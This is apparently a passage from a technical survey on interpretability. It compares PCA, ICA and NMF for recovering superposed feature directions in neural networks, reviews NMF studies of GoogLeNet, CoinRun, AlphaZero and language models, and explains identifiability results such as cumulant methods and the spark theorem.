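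*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) reviews a theorem that shows this problem is general. An exact NMF can be unique only if no component's set of nonzero neurons contains another component's set. Feature c uses both neurons, while a uses only the first and b only the second, so the true factorization cannot be unique. The same would happen in a larger layer whenever one feature wrote to all of another feature's neurons and to some others.

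Even if the component directions were fixed at a, b and c, the scores would be undetermined. An input with c alone could have scores of (0, 0, 1), (0.71, 0.71, 0) or anything in between, since all of them reproduce (0.71, 0.71). The third component could also be an arbitrary non-negative vector that no input uses. NMF minimizes only the reconstruction error, which is zero in all these cases, so the result depends on the optimizer's starting point. If two runs agreed on c, that would reflect how they were started more than the structure of the layer. Finding the true answer requires a further criterion, such as the sparsity penalty in dictionary learning, which favors (0, 0, 1) because those scores add up to 1 rather than 1.41.

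### Two features that are not perpendicular

If we remove b, the remaining features a and c are 45 degrees apart and equally strong. With two features in two dimensions there is no superposition, so any remaining failure has a different cause.

PCA still fails. The covariance matrix is now aaᵀ + ccᵀ, and its eigenvectors lie along a + c and a − c. The scores are

- first component: 0.92(f₁ + f₃)
- second component: 0.38(f₁ − f₃)

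and each owes exactly half its variance to each feature. The same happens at any angle between two equally strong features except 90 degrees, where PCA has no preferred axes, as in the earlier rotated example.

Unequal strengths help only partly. If a had 100 times the variance of c, the first component would be within 0.3 degrees of a. The second must be perpendicular to the first, so it would be about 45 degrees from c. Its score would still depend almost entirely on c, with an R² of about 0.995. PCA might therefore be good enough here for a researcher who needed only the values, but the second component would be a poor estimate of c's direction.

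*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) gives the same explanation for data spread along two slanted axes. PCA minimizes the squared error and makes the scores uncorrelated, but uncorrelated scores can still be dependent. Here f₁ + f₃ and f₁ − f₃ are uncorrelated but dependent, because when only one feature is on, one score determines the size of the other.

Even when features are perpendicular, PCA can find them only if their variances differ, and *σ-PCA* (2023) says the variances should be clearly distinct for the solution to be unique. Slightly different variances are enough in theory, but the axes estimated from a finite sample can still be unstable. *The curse of isotropy* (2023) argues that components with close eigenvalues may be arbitrary mixtures of more interpretable factors, and recommends interpreting the subspace they span instead. This is sensible advice for a layer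 with many features of similar strength, but a subspace containing ten features is much less informative than the ten individual directions.

ICA succeeds with a and c. Whitening sends a to (0.71, 0.71) and c to (0.71, −0.71), which are perpendicular and have length 1. By the kurtosis rules, a rotation that isolates the two features gives a total kurtosis twice that of one feature, while the PCA axes give a total equal to that of one feature. The rotation with the largest total therefore yields f₁ and f₃ exactly. In the original neurons, the two scores are x₁ − x₂ and 1.41x₂, and the matching directions are a and c. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) describes a similar pair of slanted sources, where ICA finds both and the direction of greatest variance matches neither.

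Wang and Seigal state the standard theorem on when ICA succeeds. With as many sources as measurements, independent sources and an invertible mixing matrix, ICA can identify the directions if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. The result extends to n below d if the feature directions are linearly independent. Gaussian sources are a problem because, as *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains, rotating a set of independent Gaussians with equal variances leaves their joint distribution the same, so the original axes cannot be recovered from the data. Sparse features are strongly non-Gaussian. Independence is the more doubtful assumption for a real network. Kurtosis is also fragile in practice. Hyvärinen and Oja note that a few extreme values can dominate its estimate, and they recommend other measures for that reason.

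NMF finds the direction of a but does not determine the direction of c. The activations now fill only the cone between a and c, which is the lower half of the quadrant. One component must still be a, because the data reach the horizontal axis and no component can point below it. The other can be any direction from c up to the vertical axis.

NMF recovers the direction a but may get its values wrong, whereas for c it recovers the values but may get the direction wrong. The score on the second direction, whatever that direction is, is proportional to x₂ and so to f₃ alone. The score on a is f₁ plus some multiple of f₃, which is zero only if the second direction is c. Gillis and Rajkó study this kind of partial uniqueness, which chemists had encountered when separating the spectra of mixed compounds.

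### When NMF gives a unique answer

For two components, Gillis and Rajkó give an exact condition. The solution is unique if and only if

- each direction has a positive entry at some neuron where the other has a zero, and
- each feature is on for some input where the other is off.

Sparse, independent features easily meet the second requirement. In a layer with only two neurons, the first is met only if the directions lie on the neuron axes, so NMF cannot give a unique answer for any two features that are not perpendicular. With a third neuron, the features can have directions (1, 0, 1)/√2 and (0, 1, 1)/√2, which are 60 degrees apart. Each feature still has a neuron to itself, and NMF with two components recovers both exactly. ICA would also recover them, while PCA would again return their sum and difference if they were equally strong.

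With more components, the known conditions guarantee a unique answer but may be stronger than necessary. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the earliest results require every feature to occur alone on at least one input and each direction to have a zero at a different neuron. The first requirement is called separability. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces it to the analysis of aerial and satellite images, where it means that each material appears alone in at least one pixel.

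Separability is harder to satisfy as the number of features grows. With 512 independent features that are each on for 1% of inputs, a given feature occurs alone about once in 17,000 inputs, so a large data set could still contain such inputs. With 4,096 such features, this would practically never happen. Fu and colleagues describe a weaker condition that doesn't require any feature to occur alone, only that the scores and the directions are spread widely enough. This condition is computationally hard to check and still requires some zeros in both factors.

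NMF's accuracy depends heavily on those zeros. In simulations with three components, Fu and colleagues found that plain NMF recovered the scores with a mean squared error of about 0.00001 when 35% of the entries in the directions were zero. The error was 0.008 with no zeros and 0.35 when the directions had negative entries. With 15 components, the errors in the same three cases were 0.001, 0.13 and 0.33. If features in a real layer contribute at least a little to every neuron, NMF may therefore return mixtures even when n is well below d.

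Even with zeros in the right places, a nonnegative factorization may not be unique. Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, reproduce an example with three components in six dimensions. Every direction has two zeros, and no direction's nonzero positions include all of another's. Yet a second exact factorization exists, and its directions all differ from the original three.

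### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

PCA mixed the features both with b in the layer and after its removal, when there was no superposition. Polysemantic PCA components in a real network could therefore result from slanted feature directions alone, so they are little evidence about whether n exceeds d. ICA is more informative, because removing b was enough to make its answer exact.

For NMF, an extra rule can separate the two causes. Fu and colleagues discuss minimum-volume methods, which choose the tightest cone that still encloses the data. For a and c, the edges of that cone lie along a and c, so the rule picks out the correct answer, which plain NMF leaves undetermined. In the simulations without zeros, a method of this kind cut the error from 0.008 to 0.00003 for three components. It fails on the layer with all three features because c lies inside the cone between a and b. Including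 c does not change the cone, so the cone's shape gives no information about c's direction.

ICA's scores can also be checked without knowing the true features. Shlens advises measuring how dependent the recovered scores are, since ICA is supposed to make them independent. In the two-feature layer, the scores are independent. With all three features, they are uncorrelated but not independent, because both rise whenever c comes on. For independent scores with mean zero and variance 1, the average of y₁²y₂² is 1, but in the three-feature layer it is about 9.9.

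A large value rules out independent features with n at most d, provided the optimizer has found the best rotation and there is enough data to trust the average. It doesn't establish superposition, because two features that tend to occur together would also give dependent scores, even in a layer with more neurons than features.

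## Non-negative matrix factorization in image and game-playing networks

Researchers first applied NMF to trained networks to make readable displays, rather than to list every feature in a layer or find out whether n exceeds d. They therefore used few components, and their results are weaker evidence about superposition than they might seem.

The work grew out of feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image step by step until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. In 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev made demonstrations that combined such images with dimensionality reduction, which replaces many numbers with fewer. Chris Olah extended the idea in early 2017. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues then applied it to GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018).

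### Six groups for one photograph

GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same set of pattern detectors, called channels, at every position of an image. Each position has its own activation vector with one coordinate per channel, so d is the number of channels.

The activations of one layer on one photograph are tens of thousands of numbers, too many for a person to inspect. Summing them over channels loses what the network detected, and summing them over positions loses where it was. Olah and colleagues wanted groupings at "human scale". Many channels and positions are active together, so they expected that a person could treat each such set as one unit, and they used matrix factorization to find the sets.

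The code published with Lucid, a library for visualizing networks, shows the procedure:

1. Run one photograph through GoogLeNet and record the activations of a middle layer, which has 14 × 14 positions and 528 channels.
2. Flatten the grid of positions, so that the activation matrix X has 196 rows and 528 columns.
3. Run NMF with a small k. The code uses six components for a picture of a dog and a cat, and five for a picture of flowers.
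4. Fold each component's scores back into a 14 × 14 grid, which gives a heat map of where in the photograph the component is active.
5. Use feature visualization to make an image that strongly activates the component's direction.
6. Estimate the component's effect on a class by multiplying its part of the activations by the gradient of the class score and adding up the products.

For the dog and cat, two of the six components each added about 3.75 to the score for "Labrador retriever" and slightly lowered the score for "tiger cat". Another added about 1.2 to "tiger cat" and took 0.5 from "Labrador retriever". These figures are linear approximations, so they only roughly estimate the effect of removing a component.

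Olah and colleagues chose NMF partly because it requires non-negative activations, which ReLU networks produce. In their experience, its components also seemed more independent and meaningful than those found without the non-negativity constraint. They judged this by eye, and the NMF components described the activations less efficiently. According to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), Zhang and colleagues compared k-means clustering, PCA and NMF on image networks in 2021 and found NMF's concepts the most interpretable.

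The article warns that the groups describe one image and that reusing them on another "would not be effective". In the additive model, the feature directions are the same for every input, so if the groups were feature directions, they would also work on other images.

A small example shows why they need not carry over. Suppose two features always occur together in one photograph, with feature 1 twice as strong as feature 2. Wherever they occur, they contribute t(2w₁ + w₂) to the activation, where only t varies with position. A single component with direction 2w₁ + w₂ describes this contribution exactly, and nothing in the photograph's activations could separate w₁ from w₂. If the next photograph has the features in different proportions, the best direction is different too.

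Using one photograph also imposes a limit tighter than d. The matrix has only 196 rows, so the activations span at most 196 of the layer's 528 dimensions. With 196 components, NMF could reproduce them exactly by giving each position its own component.

Olah and colleagues already knew that some of GoogLeNet's neurons were polysemantic, such as those that respond to both cats and cars. One remedy they suggested was rotating the axes to separate the components better, but no rotation can separate every feature if n exceeds d.

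### Directions shared between images

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) published a similar method a few months later in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*. They believed nobody had applied NMF to a trained network's activations before, so the two groups probably arrived at the idea separately. Collins and colleagues preferred NMF to PCA because NMF combines components only by adding them.

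For each set of 5 to 41 photographs of the same subject, they stacked the activation vectors from every position in every image and ran NMF once on the stack. The images in a set therefore share the same directions, so a component can mark the same body part in each image.

They also increased k one step at a time. For photographs of a gymnast, a single component covered most of the body. With two components, one covered the midsection and the other the limbs. With three, the arms and legs had separate components, and a fourth component picked out the beam. The layer has d = 512 channels, so k was far below d in all of these factorizations. A component that responds to both arms and legs may therefore be mixed only because k is too small, which can be checked by increasing k to see whether the component splits.

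*CRAFT* (2022) took sharing further by running NMF on the activations of many image crops and keeping the resulting directions as a "concept bank". For a new image, it holds these directions fixed and solves only for the non-negative scores that best reproduce the activations. This gives the directions a stable meaning across images, which is closer to direction recovery than factorizing each photograph separately. However, the bank still contains only as many directions as the user specifies.

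### Sixteen directions in a CoinRun agent

In 2020 researchers applied NMF to a network that plays CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The network learned by trial and error, with a reward only for collecting the coin, and after training it failed about one level in 200. The researchers concentrated on a layer with just 32 channels because they found the other layers much harder to interpret.

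They recorded a few thousand frames of play, stacked the activation vectors from every position of every frame, and ran NMF with 16 components. For each component, they looked at the patches of screen where it was most active and wrote a label by hand. Some labels name one thing, such as "Coin", "Step" and "Buzzsaw obstacle". Four name two:

- "Velocity info or left edge of screen"
- "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform"
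- "Agent or enemy moving right"
- "Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?"

Two other labels, "Left end of platform" and "Right end of platform", each appear twice. The factorization thus produced some components that looked to a person like the same thing and others that each covered two things.

Superposition would produce mixed labels, but so could other things. Having too few components, the explanation for the gymnast example, is less convincing here. The researchers report that their NMF directions were usually close to a single channel, so most of the mixing must already have been in the channels. Superposition could be responsible, but so could the training process or feature directions that don't align with the channels. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which noise in the neurons made them polysemantic.

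Some of the mixing may come from the labels rather than the network. "Agent or enemy moving right" describes two things to a player, but the network might store a single feature for a character moving right. The labels are also based on a few patches with little surrounding context.

The component labeled "Coin" also mixed features, but in a different way. The game shows the agent's velocity as squares of varying brightness in the top left corner of every frame. When the researchers checked each screen position separately, they found that the coin component also responded strongly to one of these squares when the agent was moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so later layers could distinguish the two by position. Sharing a direction in this way need not cause interference, and a layer might do it even when it has unused dimensions. A label based on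 a component's strongest examples can therefore miss other features that the component represents.

The number of levels an agent trained on also affected how many components people could interpret. The team trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 different levels, extracted eight components from each agent, and had two researchers judge how many made sense. On average, 20% of the components made sense for agents trained on 100 levels, compared with 84% for agents trained on 100,000. The layer size and number of components were the same throughout, so the limit of d components cannot explain the difference by itself.

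The researchers argued that an agent needs general features only if its training is varied enough, and can otherwise memorize details that mean nothing to a person. They called the ratings subjective and noisy, and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. These flaws alone probably don't explain such a large gap, but the number of features may also have changed with training, and nobody measured whether it did.

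### Removing the buzzsaw direction

Labels describe when a component is active, not whether the network uses it. To study use, the CoinRun team factorized attributions, which estimate how much each activation contributes to an output. The output here was the network's value estimate, roughly its estimated chance of finishing the level. If a is the layer's activations and F is the rest of the network up to that output, the attribution is

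a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The integral averages the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual values, and the entries of the result add up to F(a) − F(0).

Attributions can be negative, which NMF does not allow, so the researchers separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows of the matrix. With only four components, this gave directions for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and agents or enemies moving right. Factorizing activations with so few components usually gave less relevant directions, because a pattern can be strong in the activations and still have little effect on the output.

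The team then edited the network to ignore one direction v. They multiplied the weights of the next layer by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

which removes the part of every activation vector that lies along v. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
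| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made failures at buzzsaws 34 times as common and left other failures about the same. This is much stronger evidence than a label because it shows that the agent uses information in that direction to avoid buzzsaws. The second edit was less specific because failures at enemies moving right also rose, perhaps because enemies can turn around. In both cases, v was close to a single channel, and switching off that channel would have had nearly the same effect, so NMF was mainly useful for identifying the channel.

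The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers instead made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed at them on 32.20% of levels, so the edit produced only about 39% of the possible increase in failures. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The researchers concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

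The team had designed the network without connections that bypass layers, so all the agent's information about the current frame passes through the edited layer's 32 channels. Any other way of detecting buzzsaws must also use that layer, so some information about them must remain in its other 31 dimensions.

Superposition could explain why it remains, but so could ordinary redundancy. A layer with more dimensions than features can store two features that both indicate a buzzsaw, perhaps one for its shape and another for an arrangement of colors. The direction v could also be slightly wrong. If the true feature direction makes an angle θ with v, removing v leaves a fraction sin θ of the feature's signal, which is 17% at 10 degrees and 50% at 30 degrees. NMF can make errors of this size even when n is no greater than d, because its solution is often not unique. We therefore cannot infer from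 a partial edit whether the layer has more features than dimensions.

### Thirty-six factors in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined whether its network had developed anything like human chess concepts. They mostly looked for concepts they had defined in advance, but also used NMF to look for patterns they had not thought of.

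The network has 20 blocks of layers. The output of each block has 256 channels for every square of the board and is never negative, because each block ends in a ReLU. For each block, McGrath and colleagues took 640,000 activation vectors from 10,000 chess positions and reduced the 256 channels to 36 components. According to Hänni and colleagues, McGrath's team settled on 36 after trying a range of numbers. The 20 blocks gave 720 components in total, which McGrath's team published online.

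McGrath and colleagues interpreted each component by drawing its score for each square on the board. In the first block, one component showed the squares that the player's pieces could reach by moving up to three squares diagonally toward the upper right. Later blocks had more complete versions, and a matching set of components showed the opponent's diagonal moves. Each convolution passes information only between neighboring squares, so the network needs several blocks to compute a long move.

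A more complicated component in the third block had a score that rose with the number of the opponent's pieces that could move to a square, which would help in judging exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for the current player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

These interpretations fit most of the randomly chosen positions displayed in the paper. McGrath and colleagues wanted further evidence before calling an interpretation definitive, preferably from a test that changes the input and measures the response. They reported no such test for these components, so the evidence for the AlphaZero interpretations is weaker than the evidence for the CoinRun buzzsaw direction.

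McGrath and colleagues left most components in the later blocks unexplained. They gave selected examples but did not report how many components they could interpret, so there is no success rate to compare with other methods. Most of the later components are also unexplained in the journal version, which has the same title (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022).

McGrath and colleagues suggested three possible reasons why some components were hard to interpret. The number of components might be wrong. The activations for a square might no longer describe that square, because nothing in the network forces them to stay aligned with the board. A component might also represent something too complex to understand without first understanding earlier layers. They did not mention superposition, which would also make components hard to interpret. People may also lack the relevant concepts. *Bridging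 the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a later paper, looks for chess knowledge that the network has and people do not.

The search for predefined concepts gives some idea of what the 36 components might have missed. McGrath and colleagues trained linear readouts for 116 concepts of their own, such as forks and pins, and others taken from the chess program Stockfish. Many could be predicted well from the activations. The readouts covered more concepts than NMF had components, but the comparison is loose because each readout used all 16,384 activations for the whole board, while NMF described one square at a time. Many chess concepts are also closely related, so 116 readable concepts would not imply 116 separate feature directions.

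### Ecco and language models

*Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) brought the same kind of display to language models. Ecco is a software library that can run NMF on a model's neuron activations as the model processes a passage, then color each token by how active a component is. In one example, Alammar extracted ten components from the first layer's activations on a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. One was active mainly on pronouns. Others were active at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, which suggests that the neurons in those components respond to a token's position.

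As in the GoogLeNet example, these components describe a single input. Ecco's *NMF* tool returns at most as many components as there are tokens in the text, however many neurons the model has. It also sets negative activations to zero, because the models it supports use a smooth variant of ReLU whose output can be slightly negative. Later researchers avoided this zeroing with semi-non-negative factorization, which allows negative entries in one of the two factors.

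Alammar recommended treating such displays as a source of hypotheses to test. For example, a single passage cannot show whether the pronoun component would respond to pronouns in other texts, or to other words that the passage does not contain.

### Summary and inventory

A few components can summarize a layer's main patterns, but a full inventory of its features would need a separate component for each one. The table compares the number of components used in the projects above with the number of dimensions.

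| Network | Data factorized together | Dimensions (d) | Components (k) | k as a share of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | One photograph | 528 | 6 | 1% |
| VGG-19, used by Collins and colleagues | 5 to 41 photographs | 512 | 1 to 4 | Under 1% |
| CoinRun agent | A few thousand frames | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| AlphaZero, each block | 10,000 chess positions | 256 | 36 | 14% |
| DistilGPT-2, example in Ecco's documentation | One text | About 18,000 | 32 | 0.2% |

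In all of these cases, the number of components k, rather than the layer's dimension d, limited how many features NMF could separate. Suppose one of AlphaZero's blocks stored 256 features in perpendicular directions, with no superposition. With 36 components, at least 220 features would still have no component of their own. The unexplained components in the later blocks are therefore not evidence that the number of features n exceeds d. The CoinRun agent comes closest to a test because its k of 16 is half its d of 32, but even 20 features, which could fit in 32 dimensions without superposition, would outnumber the components.

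A larger k would not have turned these summaries into complete lists of the network's features either, because at k = d NMF has a trivial solution that returns the original channels. A small k is an advantage for a summary. Six heat maps can help someone see why GoogLeNet scored one class above another, even if each map combines dozens of features. But those six components would be a poor basis for claiming that the network has no feature for, say, dog collars.

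Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, came closer to attempting an inventory of the same network, GoogLeNet, which is also called InceptionV1. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five early layers, with two to eight times as many atoms as dimensions. The training data came from the whole ImageNet photograph collection, so the atoms were not tied to one picture.

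Earlier researchers had found neurons in GoogLeNet that detect curves at particular orientations, but none for some orientations. Gorton found SAE atoms for several of the missing orientations. One neuron responded to curves at two very different orientations, and the SAE divided it mainly into three atoms, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. A stronger sparsity penalty weakened the third atom and strengthened the other two.

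Gorton presented these as examples, not as a systematic survey. They show that an overcomplete dictionary can separate responses that a neuron combines, which none of the NMF projects attempted on this scale. They do not establish how many curve features the network stores. Orientation is continuous, so a larger dictionary might divide it more finely regardless of that number. The double-curve atom also depended on the strength of the penalty, which Gorton chose.

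## What makes more directions than dimensions recoverable

To conclude that the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary, such as Gorton's, are directions the network uses, a researcher needs an assumption that rules out other sets of directions that fit the same activations. The d-component limit restricts what a basis can express, but the activations may still contain enough information to locate every feature direction. Independence between features can make that information usable, and so can sparsity.

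### Independent features and their directions

Standard ICA can recover at most d directions because it assumes a square mixing matrix, not because it assumes that features are independent. If the features are independent and non-Gaussian, and no two of their directions are collinear (on the same line), the distribution of the activations determines those directions even when n exceeds d.

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) introduced the theorem that, in the square case (n = d), ICA can tolerate one Gaussian feature but not two. Wang and Seigal trace this result to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Under that theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian.

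Suppose that no feature is Gaussian and that ICA has found d independent scores. Each score is a weighted sum of features, and no feature can appear in two scores. With d features and d scores, each score must therefore contain exactly one feature. This still holds if a single feature is Gaussian, because two scores that shared only that feature would be correlated.

The same reasoning shows that when n exceeds d, no choice of d directions can make the scores independent. If the scores were independent, each feature could appear in only one of them, so at least two features would share a score and appear in no other. Those two features would then move x along the same line, which contradicts the assumption that no two directions are collinear. This is why both ICA scores in the three-feature layer still rose whenever c came on.

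Eriksson and Koivunen, in *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*, distinguish three goals that are easy to confuse when n = d. They study complex-valued signals, but the definitions are the same for real ones:

- A model is identifiable if the distribution of x determines the directions, up to order and scale.
- It is unique if the distribution of x also determines how the values of each feature are distributed.
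- It is separable if a linear map can recover the feature values themselves.

Identifiability is the condition for recovering feature directions, and separability is the condition for recovering feature values linearly. Separability requires n to be at most d, even if no feature is Gaussian, by the same rank argument that limits linear readouts. In the NMF literature, separability instead means that each feature occurs alone on some input.

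Eriksson and Koivunen give an example with four features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). All four features have non-Gaussian values, and two also contain Gaussian noise. The activations would have the same distribution whether the noise was in the first two features or the last two. That distribution determines all four directions but not which features are noisy.

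Wang and Seigal write that once n exceeds d, "we can no longer recover the sources". This is true for linear recovery and for features that can take any value, but some nonlinear decoders can still recover the features, as the lookup table did for the three-feature layer.

### How the distribution reveals a direction

The information about extra directions comes from cumulants, a family of statistics that includes the covariance (order two) and the undivided kurtosis from the worked example (order four). For independent features, the cumulants of x are sums with one term per feature. In a layer with two neurons, the cumulant that uses x₁ r times and x₂ s times is

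κᵣₛ = Σᵢ λᵢ pᵢʳ qᵢˢ

where feature i has direction (pᵢ, qᵢ) and λᵢ is its own cumulant of order r + s.

Suppose a researcher knows that two of the three features in the worked example lie along the neuron axes and wants to find the direction (p, q) of the third. Features along the axes contribute nothing to cumulants that involve both neurons, so the third feature alone determines κ₂₁ = λp²q and κ₁₂ = λpq². Dividing κ₁₂ by κ₂₁ gives q/p, the slope of the third feature's direction, which is 1 for c.

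If the researcher knows none of the three directions, the fifth-order cumulants determine all of them, but the third-order ones do not. In two dimensions there are six fifth-order cumulants, as many as there are unknowns (three angles and three strengths).

Every cumulant of a Gaussian above order two is zero, so if c were Gaussian, κ₂₁ and κ₁₂ would both vanish and only the covariance λpq would remain. We could not determine both the slope of the direction and the strength of the feature from that one number.

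### One Gaussian feature

When n exceeds d, therefore, even one Gaussian feature can make a direction unrecoverable. Wang and Seigal's counterexample, which the worked example mentioned without its details, has two neurons:

x₁ = e₁ + g₁ + g₂ and x₂ = e₂ + 2g₂

Here e₁ and e₂ have exponential distributions, g₁ and g₂ are standard Gaussians, and all four are independent. These activations fit two different sets of features:

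| Direction | Feature value in the first account | Direction | Feature value in the second account |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | e₁ | (1, 0) | e₁ + g₁ |
| (0, 1) | e₂ − g₁ + g₂ | (0, 1) | e₂ |
| (1, 1) | g₁ + g₂ | (1, 2) | g₂ |

Both accounts reproduce x₁ and x₂ exactly. The features are independent in both, because g₁ + g₂ and g₂ − g₁ are independent Gaussians. A researcher therefore could not determine from any amount of data whether the third direction is (1, 1) or (1, 2).

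Only the Gaussian feature's direction is ambiguous here, since the other two directions are the same in both accounts. More generally, Wang and Seigal cite a theorem that the directions of the non-Gaussian features are unique no matter how many Gaussian features there are. So in principle, the directions of sparse features could still be recovered from a layer with a Gaussian background, such as noise or the sum of many weak features.

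Wang and Seigal give an exact condition for recovering all the directions wᵢ when one feature may be Gaussian. The directions are recoverable if and only if bbᵀ is a weighted sum of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ only when the vector b is collinear with some wᵢ. Any three directions in a plane fail this test. A symmetric 2-by-2 matrix has three free entries, so weighted sums of the three matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ produce every symmetric 2-by-2 matrix, including bbᵀ for every b.

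Larger layers have more room. For generic directions, meaning all arrangements except a set of probability zero, the condition holds whenever

n ≤ d(d − 1)/2

Counting dimensions makes this threshold plausible. A symmetric d-by-d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, while one of the form bbᵀ is determined by the d entries of b. Weighted sums of n fixed matrices should therefore start to include new matrices of that form once n exceeds d(d + 1)/2 − d = d(d − 1)/2. Two features in two dimensions and four in three dimensions are also recoverable, although they exceed the threshold by one. For some values of d, whether one feature above the threshold is recoverable depends on the particular directions. With two or more features above the threshold, recovery always fails.

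At d = 512, the threshold is 130,816 features, about 255 times the number of dimensions. The earlier example, with 4,096 features, is far below it, but the threshold assumes that the feature directions are generic. If the Gaussian feature's direction lies in the same plane as two other feature directions, the two-neuron counterexample applies inside that plane, however large d is.

Wang and Seigal also turned the theory into an algorithm for data with one Gaussian source. It decomposes the fourth-order cumulants to get the non-Gaussian directions, then uses the covariance matrix to search for the remaining one. They tested it on synthetic data, small photographs and measurements of proteins in cells. Applying it to a layer with 512 dimensions would require estimating about 2.9 billion distinct fourth-order cumulants from samples. Hyvärinen and Oja warn that a few extreme values can dominate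 kurtosis estimates, and the same would apply to estimates of these cumulants.

The larger obstacle is the assumption that features are independent. Real features are correlated, as in the example of "December" and "Christmas", and these correlations add terms to the cumulants that the formula above leaves out. Researchers have run standard ICA on language models, and switching to an overcomplete version would not fix this problem.

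### When a sparse code is unique

Features can be sparse without being independent, since they may occur together in any pattern as long as only a few are active at a time. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) describe three steps for interpreting a network. They argue that training first makes activations a linear function of the features behind the data. Sparse coding then separates those features, and a measure of interpretability is used to evaluate the result because the correct answer is unknown.

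To support the first step, Klindt and colleagues added a vision network's representations of an elephant and of a pink ball. The sum was close to the network's representation of a picture containing both. Over ten such examples, the match was better than a baseline in the network's representations but not in the raw pixels. This is modest evidence that features add, but it doesn't show whether n exceeds d. The theory behind the first step also assumes that different feature values give different activations. When n exceeds d, a linear map can do this only for a restricted set of values, such as sparse ones, so the first step already requires sparsity.

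How sparse the values must be depends on the spark of W, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Spark can differ widely from rank, the largest number of columns that are linearly independent. The three directions a, b and c have rank 2 and spark 3. If a layer with 512 dimensions stores two features in exactly opposite directions, the spark of W is 2, whatever the other directions are.

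*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states the main result: if some f with fewer than spark(W)/2 nonzero entries satisfies Wf = x, then f is the unique sparsest solution. To prove this, suppose a different vector g also satisfies Wg = x and has no more nonzero entries than f. Then W(f − g) = 0. The vector f − g has fewer than spark(W) nonzero entries, so fewer than spark(W) columns of W are linearly dependent, which contradicts the definition of spark.

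When n exceeds d, the largest possible spark is d + 1, which occurs when every set of d directions is linearly independent. Randomly chosen directions almost always have this property. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) notes that with this spark, the theorem covers up to d/2 active features. At d = 512, that is 256 active features, however many the layer stores. This limit applies even in the worst case, and according to *Spark Level Sparsity and the ℓ₁ Tail Minimization* (2016), almost all codes with fewer than d active features can in principle be recovered when the spark is d + 1.

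Regular arrangements of directions can have a much lower spark. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) considers a dictionary made of the d coordinate axes and the d waves of the discrete Fourier transform. Its spark is at most 2√d, because a sum of evenly spaced spikes can also be written as a sum of a few waves. With 1,024 dimensions, the theorem guarantees recovery of at most 31 active features, compared with 512 for directions in general position.

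When two features share one line, as in x = f₁ − f₂, the spark is 2 and the spark theorem does not guarantee recovery, even if only one feature is active. An activation of 1 could mean f₁ = 1 or f₂ = −1. If feature values cannot be negative, only the first is possible. This constraint lets a ReLU separate the two features, but the spark theorem does not use it. The ICA theorem doesn't cover this layer either, because opposite directions are collinear.

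A unique answer may still be hard to find. With 4,096 features and 20 active, there are about 10⁵⁴ sets of features to check. Basis pursuit avoids this search, but it needs stronger conditions on W. It also requires a width proportional to k log(n/k) for k active features out of n. That expression is about 106 here, but whether 512 dimensions are enough depends on the constant of proportionality, which is unknown.

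### Recovering the dictionary itself

The spark theorem assumes that W is known. Interpretability researchers have only the activations, so they need to find the directions and the codes together. Hillar and Sommer (2011) show in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the same condition on W is enough to recover both, given suitable data.

Hillar and Sommer require that W never map two different k-sparse vectors (those with at most k nonzero entries) to the same activation, which is equivalent to W having a spark greater than 2k. They proved that for every W that meets this condition, there are data sets with a unique sparse coding. This means that any dictionary with n atoms that reproduces the data exactly with k-sparse codes matches W up to the order and scale of the atoms. Their theorem requires only W to meet the condition, whereas an earlier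 theorem also required it of the competing dictionary.

The case k = 1 shows how the argument works. If there is one input for each feature, with only that feature on, the activations are multiples of w₁, …, wₙ. A competing dictionary must represent each activation as a multiple of a single atom. Two features cannot share an atom, because their directions would then be collinear. So n features need n different atoms, each pointing along one feature direction.

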